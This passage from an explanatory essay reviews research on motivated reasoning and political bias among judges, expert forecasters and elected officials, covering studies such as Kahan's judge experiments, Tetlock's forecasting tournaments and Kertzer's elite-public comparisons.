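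In the other case, the defendants had left 400 large water containers in a desert wildlife reserve on the Mexican border, where the law forbade "depositing" any "junk" or "debris". They were either volunteers who wanted migrants to find the water or construction workers who planned to drink it while building a border fence. Among members of the public with hierarchical and individualist values, 77% ruled against the volunteers and 41% against the construction workers. Among those with egalitarian and communitarian values, 52% ruled against the volunteers and 74% against the construction workers. Most judges and lawyers ruled that neither group had broken the law.

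Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how much more likely people were to find a violation when that ruling suited their values. These are the estimates in percentage points, with margins of error:

| | Water containers | Police file | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 (± 9) | 16 (± 9) | 22 (± 6) |
| Law students | 8 (± 20) | 15 (± 18) | 12 (± 14) |
| Lawyers | −1 (± 22) | 5 (± 19) | 2 (± 14) |
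| Judges | −6 (± 20) | −5 (± 14) | −5 (± 12) |

The judges were clearly less biased than the public, but the results don't rule out a small bias. Kahan and colleagues calculated that the judges' result was 20 times as likely if they had no bias as if they had a 10-point bias, but less than three times as likely as if they had a 5-point bias. The students' result is consistent with either no bias or a bias as large as the public's.

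### Why the protection is limited to professional tasks

Kahan and colleagues attribute the result to the training and experience that judges and lawyers share. Judges also spend their careers practising neutrality, but the lawyers did about as well without that practice. Kahan and colleagues don't think the shared training and experience works by making people better at reasoning in general. State judges score higher than the public on puzzles like the lily pad one, but the evidence on ordinary citizens gives little reason to expect higher scores to close a partisan gap.

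Their explanation is that experts learn to recognise patterns. A strong chess player sees at a glance that a position resembles others that turned out well, and an experienced doctor quickly thinks of the few diseases that fit a patient's symptoms. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called this skill in lawyers "situation sense". A lawyer who reads about the police officer sees a familiar problem about ignorance of the law and focuses on what the officer knew. Someone without that training has to focus on another feature, and abortion is the most noticeable one.

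This kind of skill should not help with problems outside the law. To check, Kahan and colleagues asked all participants to rate the risks of global warming, nuclear power, legal marijuana, teenage pregnancy and other contested subjects. Judges' ratings varied with their values much as the public's did. On environmental risks, the regression results imply that judges with opposing values were about 80% as far apart as comparable members of the public. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal expertise protects judges only when they reason about law.

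That conclusion may be right, but the comparison supports it less strongly than it seems to, because the legal cases gave participants a text to interpret, while the risk questions only asked for opinions. People can disagree about nuclear power because they have read different things, without misreading any of them. Giving the judges the gun-control table would have been a better test, since a congeniality gap that matched the public's would have shown more directly that their training did not carry over.

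The police case may also have been too easy for professionals. Nearly all the lawyers gave the same answer, so their values had little room to affect the result. The water case is more informative because between a quarter and 40% of lawyers in the two opposed groups found a violation, but their disagreement did not follow the predicted political pattern.

Earlier experiments on judges, which Kahan and colleagues review, point in a similar direction. In 1999, Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci asked judges and law students about research on whether the death penalty deters crime. The students' political views affected whether they would admit the research as evidence, but the judges' views did not. In both groups, however, political views were related to whether people thought the research should decide if the death penalty was constitutional. In 2015, Andrew Wistrich and colleagues found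 that judges were more lenient towards sympathetic people. A group of bankruptcy judges, for example, were more willing to cancel a student's debts if she had spent the money on her sick mother than if she had spent it on a spring-break holiday. But liberal and conservative judges responded in the same way.

### How appeal judges vote

Real court decisions look much more political. In the US federal appeal courts, panels of three judges hear most cases, and each court assigns its judges to panels at random. Sunstein, Ellman and Schkade (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, collected 4,958 published decisions on contested subjects such as abortion, affirmative action, sex discrimination and environmental rules. They classed each judge by the party of the president who had appointed them. Democratic appointees cast a liberal vote 51% of the time and Republican appointees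 38%. Panels reached a liberal result this often:

| Judges on the panel | Liberal result |
|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 34% |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 39% |
| One Republican, two Democratic | 50% |
| Three Democratic appointees | 61% |

A judge's colleagues mattered about as much as her own party. In the areas of law where the two parties' appointees voted differently, Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 63% of the time when they sat with two other Democratic appointees and 45% when they sat with two Republican ones. Republican appointees did so 44% of the time with two Democratic appointees and 30% with two other Republican ones. A Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic ones therefore cast liberal votes about as often as a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican ones.

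It is less clear why colleagues matter. The other two judges may persuade a judge, or the judge may decide that a dissent would take time, annoy them and change nothing. Sunstein and colleagues also suggest that a single judge from the other party may restrain a majority that would otherwise stretch the law. Kim (2009) observed in *Deliberation and strategy on the United States courts of appeals* that researchers had documented these panel effects well but had not established their cause. On abortion and the death penalty, where judges presumably have the firmest convictions, party made a large difference and colleagues made almost none.

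From the same data, Sunstein, Schkade and colleagues (2006) also conclude in *Studying Judges with Numbers* that the law constrains judges even in hard cases. Judges from the two parties voted almost alike on criminal appeals, federal power over commerce and compensation for property owners. On contested subjects their votes differed by 13 points, but they still often voted the same way.

Sunstein and colleagues expected to find little party difference outside contested subjects. Cohen (2025) tested this in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, using about 640,000 appeal decisions from 1985 to 2020, including routine ones. The political make-up of the panel was associated with the outcome in types of case that together account for about 90% of the total. This does not mean that politics decided 90% of cases, since the difference between panels may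 be small in each type. Democratic appointees were more likely to side with the weaker party, such as a prisoner or an immigrant, and more likely to overturn the lower court when the parties seemed equally powerful.

### How both findings can be true

Many judges deny that their politics affect their rulings. In a 2024 working paper, Cohen quotes Patricia Wald, a former chief judge of a federal appeals court, who wrote that "we are neither Democratic judges nor Republican judges". Kahan and colleagues give two reasons why the voting records may exaggerate political bias.

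People rarely go to court when they know they will lose, so the two sides usually settle a dispute if judges of all parties would agree on it. The cases that reach an appeal court are therefore disproportionately the uncertain ones. Suppose judges would agree on 95 of every 100 disputes, and only the other five go to court. A researcher who studies court records would then see only the disagreements. Those disagreements are real, but they are a poor measure of how often politics affects the law as a whole.

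The other reason is that some political disagreement is part of legal reasoning. American competition law forbids "restraint of trade" without defining it. Justice William Douglas thought the law should protect small businesses from large ones, while Judge Robert Bork thought it should protect consumers from high prices. Their views matched their politics, but each could openly defend his as an interpretation of the law, which he could not have done if he had ruled for a company because its owner belonged to his party.

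The experiment and the voting records measure different things. Kahan and colleagues kept the legal question the same and changed who would benefit, to test whether judges apply a rule the same way to people they favor and people they oppose. The voting studies compare judges who may disagree about what the rule is. A judge could treat volunteers and construction workers identically and still have been appointed by a president who shared her view of immigration law.

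However, legal philosophy can't easily explain everything in the voting records. A judge who followed her own theory of the law would not change her vote because of who sat beside her, unless she was persuaded or wanted to avoid a pointless dissent. Cohen and Dehejia, in *Judges Judging Judges*, analysed more than 400,000 cases and found that the political match between appeal judges and trial judges also matters. In cases that set a precedent, panels of Democratic appointees were 6.9 percentage points more likely to overturn a Republican trial judge than a Democratic one. The gap may partly reflect sincere disagreement with how Republican trial judges read the law. But it has grown over the last two decades, and it is what one would expect if judges were less critical of rulings from their own side.

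Kahan and colleagues also studied different judges. They recruited state judges, mostly at professional conferences, whereas presidents choose federal appeal judges partly for their views. Nobody's money or freedom depended on the state judges' answers. In *Are judges simply 'politicians in robes'?*, Evans (2015), one of Kahan's co-authors, accepts that the experiment included no constitutional question, where judges have more room to apply their own theories, and that its results may not apply to the Supreme Court.

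Kahan and colleagues think their result gives some reason to trust climate scientists and other experts within their own fields, though they say only a study of those experts could settle the matter. The evidence on economists suggests caution. Judges in the experiment could rely on an answer their profession shared, whereas researchers studying immigration or taxes often have several respectable methods and no agreement on which is best. Training seems to protect people most when their profession has already agreed on which features of a problem matter.

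### Political experts under test

A whole profession can agree and still be wrong. Lawyers learn quickly whether other lawyers accept their reading of a law, because opponents, teachers and higher courts correct them, but they don't necessarily learn whether a ruling had good effects. For policy, experts' ability to predict what will happen is often more important than their agreement.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the best-known test of this. Over nearly two decades, 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living made about 82,000 forecasts, mostly by giving probabilities to three possible outcomes, such as whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. On average they did about as well as someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules that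 projected recent trends forward. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and events they called certain failed to happen about a quarter of the time.

Specialists did no better in their own field than well-informed outsiders. Accuracy depended on how the experts thought, and much less on whether they were on the left or the right. Tetlock called those who explained most events with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who combined many ideas and doubted all of them "foxes". Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, who did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialism, where they knew enough to build a persuasive case for their favourite theory.

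Tetlock also tested how experts responded to being wrong. Before some events, he asked them how likely each outcome would be if their own theory was right, and how likely if a rival theory was right. From the ratio of these likelihoods, he could use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the outcome should change their minds. Experts whose theory had done badly changed their minds less than their own answers implied they should, especially the hedgehogs. Many said that they had been almost right, or that the predicted event was merely late. In another experiment, specialists on the Soviet Union judged invented reports of research in newly opened Kremlin archives. They found more fault with the methods when the conclusion contradicted their view of Soviet history, as the students had with studies of the death penalty.

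### Keeping score

Tetlock's experts had rarely had their forecasts checked. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran tournaments in which thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions, such as whether a certain leader would lose power by a given date. The organisers scored every forecast after the date had passed.

They used the Brier score, which is based on the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. In its simplest form, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if it happens (0.2²) and 0.64 if it doesn't (0.8²). The score gives people a reason to report what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *r*, she should expect a penalty of

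*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²,

which is smallest when *r* = *p*. Suppose she thinks her party has a 60% chance of winning an election. If she says so, her expected penalty is 0.24. If she says 90% to encourage her side, it rises to 0.33. A commentator on television pays no such price for exaggerating, and may even gain viewers.

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the team that won the tournament. They randomly assigned some volunteers to about an hour of training, which taught them to start with how often similar events had happened in the past, average different estimates and watch for common biases. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reported that trained forecasters scored 6% to 11% better than untrained ones in each of the four years. The researchers also called the top 2% of forecasters each year superforecasters. About 70% of them were still in the top 2% a year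 later, far more than luck would produce.

Better accuracy does not prove that the congeniality gap has shrunk. Most tournament questions did not divide forecasters by party, and the forecasters were volunteers who chose to spend their spare time trying to be accurate. There is some evidence, though, that keeping score also weakens political attachment. Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes found in *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2019) that people who took part in such tournaments went on to express more moderate political views.

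Skill at forecasting also has limits when conditions change quickly, because looking up how often similar things have happened works well only as long as the future resembles the past. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, asked superforecasters and subject specialists about threats to humanity and about nearer events that could be used to compare their accuracy. Its 2025 follow-up found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups on the questions settled by then. Both groups had badly underestimated progress in artificial intelligence. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 2%, and the specialists had put it at about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

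### Where expertise can build up

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about experts. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that experts develop reliable intuition only if the same signs regularly lead to the same results and the experts have long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players meet both conditions. People who pick individual shares or forecast politics many years ahead don't, though they may feel just as confident. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

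Some policy work meets these conditions fairly well. An official who estimates monthly tax receipts sees the true figure a few weeks later, and next month's receipts will depend on much the same things. Someone who plans winter hospital staffing gets a result every year. But an official who advises on a new currency or a military intervention may face such a decision once in a career, and by the time the results are clear, so many other things have changed that she can blame a bad result on almost any of them. People also tend to have strong political views on these decisions, so feedback does the least to correct motivated reasoning on the questions where it is most likely to occur.

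Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor known for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting the people whose illness he predicted. A minister could make a similar mistake by cutting the budget of a programme she expects to fail and then counting its failure as proof that she was right.

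A more common problem is that officials see only the results of the options they chose. If a grants officer rejects every application from small charities, she never learns how well they would have done, and twenty years in the job will only make her more confident that she is right. She could find out by funding a few of the rejected charities at random and comparing their results with those of the charities she chose.

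## Do officeholders change their views when shown evidence?

Telling officeholders what researchers already know would be quicker than waiting for them to learn from their own decisions, which can take years. The Danish table tests give little hope that they would take it in, since committed councillors often misread figures they disliked. But those tests measured whether councillors could say what a table showed, not whether it changed their minds. Experiments on whether evidence changes officeholders' beliefs or policies have mostly had more encouraging results.

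### Expert findings on three disputes

The political scientist Nathan Lee surveyed 690 American state and local policy-makers about needle exchanges for drug users, genetically modified (GM) food and rent control. Some first read one sentence on the experts' conclusion that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that GM food is safe to eat, or that rent control does not increase the overall supply of affordable housing. The others read nothing. All then estimated what share of the relevant experts held that view, and said how strongly they supported or opposed the policy.

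The table below converts their policy views to a scale from 0 to 100, on which 100 is the position closest to the experts' finding:

| | Democrats, no finding | Democrats, finding | Republicans, no finding | Republicans, finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For needle exchanges | 80 | 84 | 51 | 53 |
| Against a ban on GM food | 51 | 59 | 61 | 70 |
| Against rent control | 35 | 41 | 64 | 75 |

All six averages moved towards the experts, although the change on needle exchanges could be chance. The gap between the parties on rent control grew slightly, from 29 points to 34, which could also be chance.

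Lee then showed the finding to the officials who had read nothing and asked them the same questions again. Officials who had guessed that fewer than 40% of experts held the view raised their estimates by 25 to 38 points on a 100-point scale, while those who had guessed more than 60% hardly changed theirs. Policy views changed much less. Officials who had opposed the experts' position shifted by 5 to 12 points, less than one step on the seven-step scale they used.

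These results probably make the officials look slightly more responsive to evidence than they are. Someone at the bottom of a scale can only move up. Lee's repeated questions began with the words "In light of this information", which invites people to change their answers. And an official who has just read that economists doubt rent control can raise her estimate of how many economists doubt it simply by remembering the sentence. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reproduced Lee's results almost perfectly from his code, but this does not address these concerns.

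Party preferences also had some effect on how officials responded to the rent control finding. Among Republicans, 49% opposed rent control without the finding and 70% with it, while among Democrats the share rose only from 13% to 18%. The difference between these increases was statistically significant. Among the 70 officials who started out neutral, Republicans turned against rent control after reading the finding, while Democrats barely changed their views. Lee concludes that the experiment clearly supports the view that officials want to be accurate, but cannot rule out that they also want to reach particular conclusions.

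### Strong and weak evidence

A useful response to evidence also takes its quality into account. Daniel Bergan and three colleagues tested whether 232 elected local officials, including mayors and school board members, did this, and reported the results in *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* (Good Authority, 2025). The study covered two policies that conservatives tend to favour, a crime-reduction strategy called focused deterrence and "stand-your-ground" self-defence laws, and two that liberals tend to favour, cash assistance and rent control. Each official read real evidence, either strong or weak, on two of the four. For cash assistance, for example, the strong evidence came from scholarly reviews which found that such payments do not reduce work, and the weak evidence came from a local news story about one small programme in Birmingham, Alabama.

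In Bergan's study, strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence barely changed it. In Lee's survey, one sentence about expert opinion moved people by only a quarter to half a point on a similar scale. Fuller evidence may persuade better, but Bergan's estimates are also less certain, because only about 58 officials would have read each version on each policy.

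Officials in Lee's study turned against rent control after reading what economists had concluded about it, while those in Bergan's study became more favourable, by more than a point, after reading strong research on it. Both groups changed their views in response to research, but in opposite directions, so whoever chooses the evidence an official sees may have a good deal of influence over her decisions.

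Bergan and his colleagues also asked officials how good the evidence was. Conservatives found the weak evidence on rent control more convincing than liberals did, but the two sides agreed about the strong evidence. On cash assistance, conservatives were less persuaded than liberals even when the evidence was strong. On the other two policies, ideology made little difference. With so few officials in each group, these differences might be mostly due to chance.

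A much larger project suggests that officeholders are not very good at telling strong evidence from weak. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. They treated imprecise estimates, mere correlations and samples of whoever was easiest to reach as less informative, but a majority still treated unreliable evidence as informative. Bergan's finding that weak evidence hardly moves officials may therefore not hold everywhere.

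### Good news and wide margins of error

None of these experiments can show whether officials changed their views as much as they should have. Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested this in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* with 400 people, recruited mostly at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank and at workshops the two banks ran. About 85 were government policy-makers, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an invented programme on school enrolment, saw two invented study results, and then assigned the probabilities again.

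For beliefs of this kind, Bayes' rule comes down to a weighted average:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate),

where *k* is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the study's own. (Variance measures how uncertain an estimate is.) Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 3 points, and a study that is exactly as uncertain as she is finds 5 points. Then *k* is one half, and she should move to 4. If the study's variance is four times as large as hers, *k* is one fifth, and she should stop at 3.4.

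Participants gave more weight to better-than-expected results than to worse-than-expected ones. Vivalt and Coville model this as people misperceiving every result as slightly better than it is. If the official sees the study's result of 5 as 5.4, she raises her estimate to 4.2. If the study had found 1 and she saw it as 1.4, she would lower her estimate only to 2.2. Participants also paid too little attention to margins of error, so they responded too similarly to imprecise and precise studies.

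According to Vivalt and Coville, the two biases could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than an unbiased person with the same starting beliefs would, and to consider a range of plausible effects that is 31% too narrow. More studies would not necessarily help, because people who give extra weight to favourable results will come to prefer a programme with many studies and mixed results to one with few studies.

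People who run development programmes want them to work, so disappointing results are unwelcome to them. This bias has nothing to do with party. In Vivalt and Coville's study, the policy-makers initially expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to new results. Vivalt and Coville suggest that the groups may have started with different beliefs because they had previously seen different evidence. With only about 85 policy-makers, however, the study could have missed a moderate difference in bias.

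Participants took better account of a study's precision when they saw its sample size than when they saw the equivalent margin of error, so reporting sample sizes is an easy partial remedy.

Policy-makers also weigh formal evidence against advice. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, by Vivalt, Coville and Kc, found that policy-makers choosing between programmes were willing to give up 5 percentage points of estimated effect on enrolment for one that a local expert recommended. That is more than the average effect of cash payments tied to school attendance, which Vivalt and Coville put at about 4.4 points. This preference is not necessarily a bias, because a local expert may know things that a study done elsewhere cannot show, such as whether there are enough teachers for the extra pupils.

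### From belief to policy in Brazil

An official can change her mind in a survey without acting on it. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) therefore examined whether showing evidence to Brazilian mayors changed the policies they adopted. Brazilian mayors have a lot of power over local services, and an association of municipalities gave the researchers access to the mayors.

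In the first experiment, 764 municipal officials, mainly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then give up some of their lottery tickets for a trip to the United States to learn what a real study had found. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who learned the result moved their estimates towards it. They moved further when the study was large, though the difference was probably smaller than Bayes' rule would require.

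Hjort and colleagues found that, on average, the officials showed no confirmation bias. The officials also responded about equally to good and bad news, which conflicts with Vivalt and Coville's result. Hjort and colleagues warn that their estimates are imprecise, so they may have missed a bias of the size that Vivalt and Coville found. These results are averages, and roughly one official in four did not change their estimate at all.

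The second experiment measured what mayors did. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors who were due to attend a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session. It covered research showing that letters reminding people to pay their taxes increase payment. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal staff whether their town was sending such letters. In the comparison group, 32% of towns were. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points.

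The effect of an invitation was smaller, because most invited mayors did not attend. Assuming the invitation made no difference to those who stayed away, it raised the use of letters by about 4 percentage points among all invited mayors. The experiment also cannot show that the research itself was persuasive. Some mayors may have started sending letters because the session reminded them of the option, and a plain recommendation might have worked as well. But tax bureaucrats in the invited mayors' towns did come to view the letters more favorably, which suggests that the mayors passed on what they had learned.

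Reminder letters are cheap and no party opposes them, so mayors might be harder to persuade about closing a hospital. Even when a policy is uncontroversial, it can matter who delivers the evidence. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues had think tanks and newspapers on opposite political sides tell local policy-makers about the same cost-effective, non-ideological measure. Policy-makers were 65% more likely to adopt it when the organisation informing them shared their politics.

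### More accurate but just as divided

If officeholders learn from evidence, they should know more than the public, and they might also be expected to disagree less about the facts. In *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021) compared 743 American state and local officials, three-quarters of them elected, with samples of the public. The researchers scored every answer from 0 to 1. For example, when they asked how many of the 135 million votes cast in the 2016 presidential election were fraudulent, "less than a thousand" scored 1, "millions" scored 0, and the three answers in between scored 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

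The table shows average scores and the gap between the parties' scores, with the more accurate party in brackets. The gaps are adjusted for differences in age, sex, race and education.

| | Public, score | Officials, score | Public, party gap | Officials, party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the government spends more on health care or the military | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.19 (R) | 0.20 (R) |
| Share of income tax paid by the top 1% | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.18 (R) | 0.19 (R) |
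| Safety of GM food | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.12 (D) | 0.06 (R) |
| Whether needle exchanges increase drug use | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.22 (D) | 0.20 (D) |
| Amount of voter fraud | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.14 (D) | 0.30 (D) |
| Whether the world is getting warmer | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.17 (D) | 0.16 (D) |

Officials were more accurate on every item, including four about unemployment and immigration, on which the parties barely differed. Part of this lead may come from officials being older than the public and more likely to have degrees. After allowing for such differences, Lee and colleagues still found a clear lead on five of the eight national questions.

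Being better informed did not bring Democratic and Republican officials closer together. On four of the six questions in the table, the gap between the parties was almost the same among officials as among the public. On GM food, Democrats were more accurate among the public, while Republicans were slightly more accurate among officials, though the officials' gap could be due to chance. On voter fraud, the gap between the parties was twice as large among officials as among the public.

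Officials whose jobs included running elections or counting votes were also about as divided over voter fraud as other officials, and elected officials were more divided than appointed ones. Lee and colleagues ran the survey in early 2017, a few months after Donald Trump claimed that millions of people had voted illegally. Some Republican officials may have been backing their president rather than stating what they believed, as partisans in the payment experiments seem to have done.

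### Moving in the same direction and staying apart

Lee and colleagues found that officials moved towards the experts, but also that officials were as divided as the public. Both results make sense if people start with different beliefs, because they can move in the same direction and still disagree. In the schools example, a reader who was 80% sure that public schools do better than private ones became 57% sure after reading a study that pointed the other way. If her neighbour was only 20% sure before reading the same study, it would lower his odds from 1:4 to 1:12, leaving him 8% sure.

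Both readers moved in the direction of the evidence, and neither misread anything. Some political scientists call this pattern parallel persuasion. The two were 60 points apart before the study and are 49 points apart after it, but her odds are still 16 times his. As Bullock (2007) notes, Bayes' theorem does not determine what people should believe before they see the evidence, so it cannot settle whose starting belief was right.

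Even the Danish table tests fit this pattern. The most committed councillors on both sides were at least 40 percentage points more likely to name the private school as the better one when the table showed that it was, but the two sides stayed more than 40 points apart.

But different starting points can't explain a disagreement that persists after a lot of evidence. If the two neighbours read five independent studies like the first one, she would end up 1.6% sure and he 0.1% sure, so they would agree for most purposes. Scientists have published far more than five studies on whether the world is warming, and Democratic and Republican officials still disagreed. Some of those officials must have read different things, trusted different sources, misread what they saw or misreported what they believed.

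Reading a table leaves little room for reasonable disagreement, and rating a study leaves more. Support for a policy also depends on what the official values. A mayor can accept that rent control adds no affordable homes and still favour it because it protects tenants who already have affordable homes. A small change in support is therefore weak evidence of bias, and a large change does not prove that the official judged the evidence well.

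Lee's officials read a sentence that stated the conclusion, so they did not have to interpret any figures. The Brazilian mayors at the tax session had a presenter to explain the research. Officials who get a plain summary have fewer chances to misread the evidence than those who work through the figures themselves, but they depend on the summary's writer to have read the evidence fairly.

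## Elites and the public compared across many experiments

The studies of Danish councillors, aid officials and American mayors each used a different task, and several were too small to show whether elites differ from the public. A general pattern, if there is one, should be easier to see across many studies. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer looked for one in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). He collected 26 studies, each of which ran the same randomised experiment on ordinary people and on elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Guntermann and Lenz later rechecked his results in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (2022).

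Kertzer's comparison included Baekgaard and colleagues' experiments on Danish councillors, but many of the other studies had nothing to do with how people read evidence. Some tested the effect of newspaper opinion articles, or how people behave in a lobbying game. The results therefore describe how alike elites and the public are in general, and provide little direct evidence about confirmation bias.

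### Comparing reactions

Kertzer asked whether a treatment, the thing experimenters vary between randomly chosen groups, changes elites' answers as much as the public's. Peez describes a later example of this comparison in *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues*. In the winter of 2022–23, 253 staff of the US executive branch and 1,004 members of the public said whether they supported more sanctions on Russia. Some first learned that, according to polls, 80% of the public supported more sanctions.

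| | Support without the poll | Support with the poll | Effect of the poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 54.8% | 70.4% | 15.6 points |
| Executive staff | 68.0% | 76.3% | 8.3 points |

Kertzer's measure compares the two effects, which differ by 7.3 points, and leaves out the 13-point gap in initial support. If half of each group saw the poll, the 7.3-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so it would count as "not significantly different" even though the public moved almost twice as far as the staff.

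Kertzer made 162 comparisons of this kind, and 39 of them (24%) showed a significant difference. About eight would be significant by chance even if elites and the public always reacted identically, so he applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, here to the usual 5%. Nineteen comparisons (12%) remained significant, each with a p-value of about 0.006 or less. In the other 88%, Kertzer found no significant difference between elites and the public.

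### Who elites are

Kertzer also compared the opinions of 5,741 foreign-policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public who answered the same questions about foreign policy in American surveys between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After he adjusted for traits such as age and education, it ranged from 0.76 in 1998 to 0.90 in 1986.

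An invented example shows why the adjustment matters. Suppose 80% of graduates and 40% of other people favour a trade deal. If a quarter of the public are graduates, 50% of the public favour it. If all leaders have degrees and favour the deal at the same rate as other graduates, 80% of them do. The 30-point gap might look like the result of expertise in trade, but it arises only because all the leaders have degrees.

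Kertzer concluded that many gaps between elite and public opinion come from this difference in composition rather than from elites' knowledge of the subject. Peez likewise found that the gaps over sanctions shrank when staff were compared with similar citizens. The economist Tyler Cowen went further in *Are the elites worse than you think?* (Marginal Revolution, 2020), taking Kertzer's result to mean that elites argue from the biases of their class and background.

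The data don't support so strong a conclusion. Adjusting for education removes the effects of both social class and what people learned at university. If graduates favour trade because they have studied economics, leaders who agree with them may be drawing on knowledge too. A high correlation can also hide a large gap, since it would be 1 even if leaders were exactly 20 points more favourable than the public on every question. Demographic differences don't fully explain why elites know more, because Lee and colleagues' American officials still did better than the public on most factual questions after similar adjustments.

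Guntermann and Lenz compared elites' and the public's answers in Kertzer's experiments, on foreign policy and other subjects, using only people who had received no treatment. The two groups' answers had a correlation of 0.87 without any adjustment, which leaves less for differences in composition to explain. But this figure combines very different questions, and some are probably about things almost everyone supports or opposes.

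### When a treatment moves nobody

Guntermann and Lenz removed 23 of Kertzer's comparisons, such as placebos and questions that had nothing to do with politics. They also combined similar treatments from the same study to make the estimates more precise. Kertzer's main result survived, but the share of comparisons that differed varied a good deal:

| Comparisons included | Number | Share that differed after correction |
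|---|---|---|
| All of Kertzer's | 162 | 12% |
| Without placebos and similar cases | 139 | 12% |
| With similar treatments combined | 90 | 23% |
| Treatment significantly affected the public | 28 | 43% |
| Treatment significantly affected elites | 30 | 63% |

Most treatments had no detectable effect on either group. Guntermann and Lenz report that 28 treatments clearly moved one group and 30 the other, out of 139, although these counts seem to come from the 90 combined comparisons. With either total, no more than a third of the treatments clearly moved the public, and no more than a third clearly moved elites. When neither group clearly moved, elites and the public differed in only 7% of comparisons.

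Kertzer's method counts elites and the public as alike when a treatment changes nobody's answers, because its effect is close to zero in both groups. This can also happen when participants aren't paying attention, and the result then doesn't show whether the groups would respond alike if they were. Only 13 of the treatments came with a check that participants had noticed or understood them, and in six of those the two groups differed.

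Small samples cause a similar problem. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has an 11% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose each of Kertzer's comparisons had a 24% chance, about twice as high. Even if all 162 treatments affected elites and the public differently, only about 39 comparisons would be significant, which is the number he found before the correction. We therefore can't tell from Kertzer's count whether the two groups usually react alike or usually differ by too little for the studies to detect.

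The 63% figure is probably too high. It comes from treatments selected for their effect on elites, and some of those effects will look strong only by chance, which also makes the difference from the public look larger. The figure also rests on only thirty treatments. Some of Kertzer's null results are informative, because a few very large studies estimated differences close to zero. It therefore remains unclear how often elites and the public react differently to something that really affects them, but 12% is likely too low.

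Some exceptions are very important. In an experiment by Steven Rosenzweig, members of the public expected voters to reject candidates who supported political violence, while politicians thought such support might, if anything, help a candidate.

### Errors that have nothing to do with evidence

Politicians sometimes do worse than the public. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision tasks to serving legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found them as prone as other people to several well-known errors, or more so. The researchers interviewed hundreds of legislators face to face and put the same questions to thousands of citizens, according to the University of Toronto's *This fallacy may explain why U.S. Republicans have made some unpopular decisions*.

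In one task, described in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*, legislators had to decide whether to extend a government loan programme for small businesses and commit more money to it, although it had not recovered its original investment. The researchers varied the size of this past loss, known as a sunk cost. Legislators let it influence them more than citizens did, much as World Bank staff had with their failing project.

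Legislators also had a stronger preference than citizens for whichever policy the researchers described as the existing one, and wording strongly affected their choices. In the standard test of wording effects, participants choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 people. Most prefer to save 200 people for certain rather than take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, most prefer a one-in-three chance that nobody will die to the certainty that 400 people will. Sheffer and Loewen (2018), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, found that wording of this kind also changed the choices of 440 local politicians in the United States.

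None of these errors is confirmation bias or motivated reasoning. A legislator can read the loan programme's accounts correctly, wish for no particular result, and still waste money on it because of what it has already cost. In real life the errors may combine with motivated reasoning, because a legislator who voted for the programme has a reason to see signs of recovery in the figures. The tasks suggest that holding office gives little general protection against poor judgement, so there is less reason to expect it to protect against bias in particular.

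### Rules that favour one's own party

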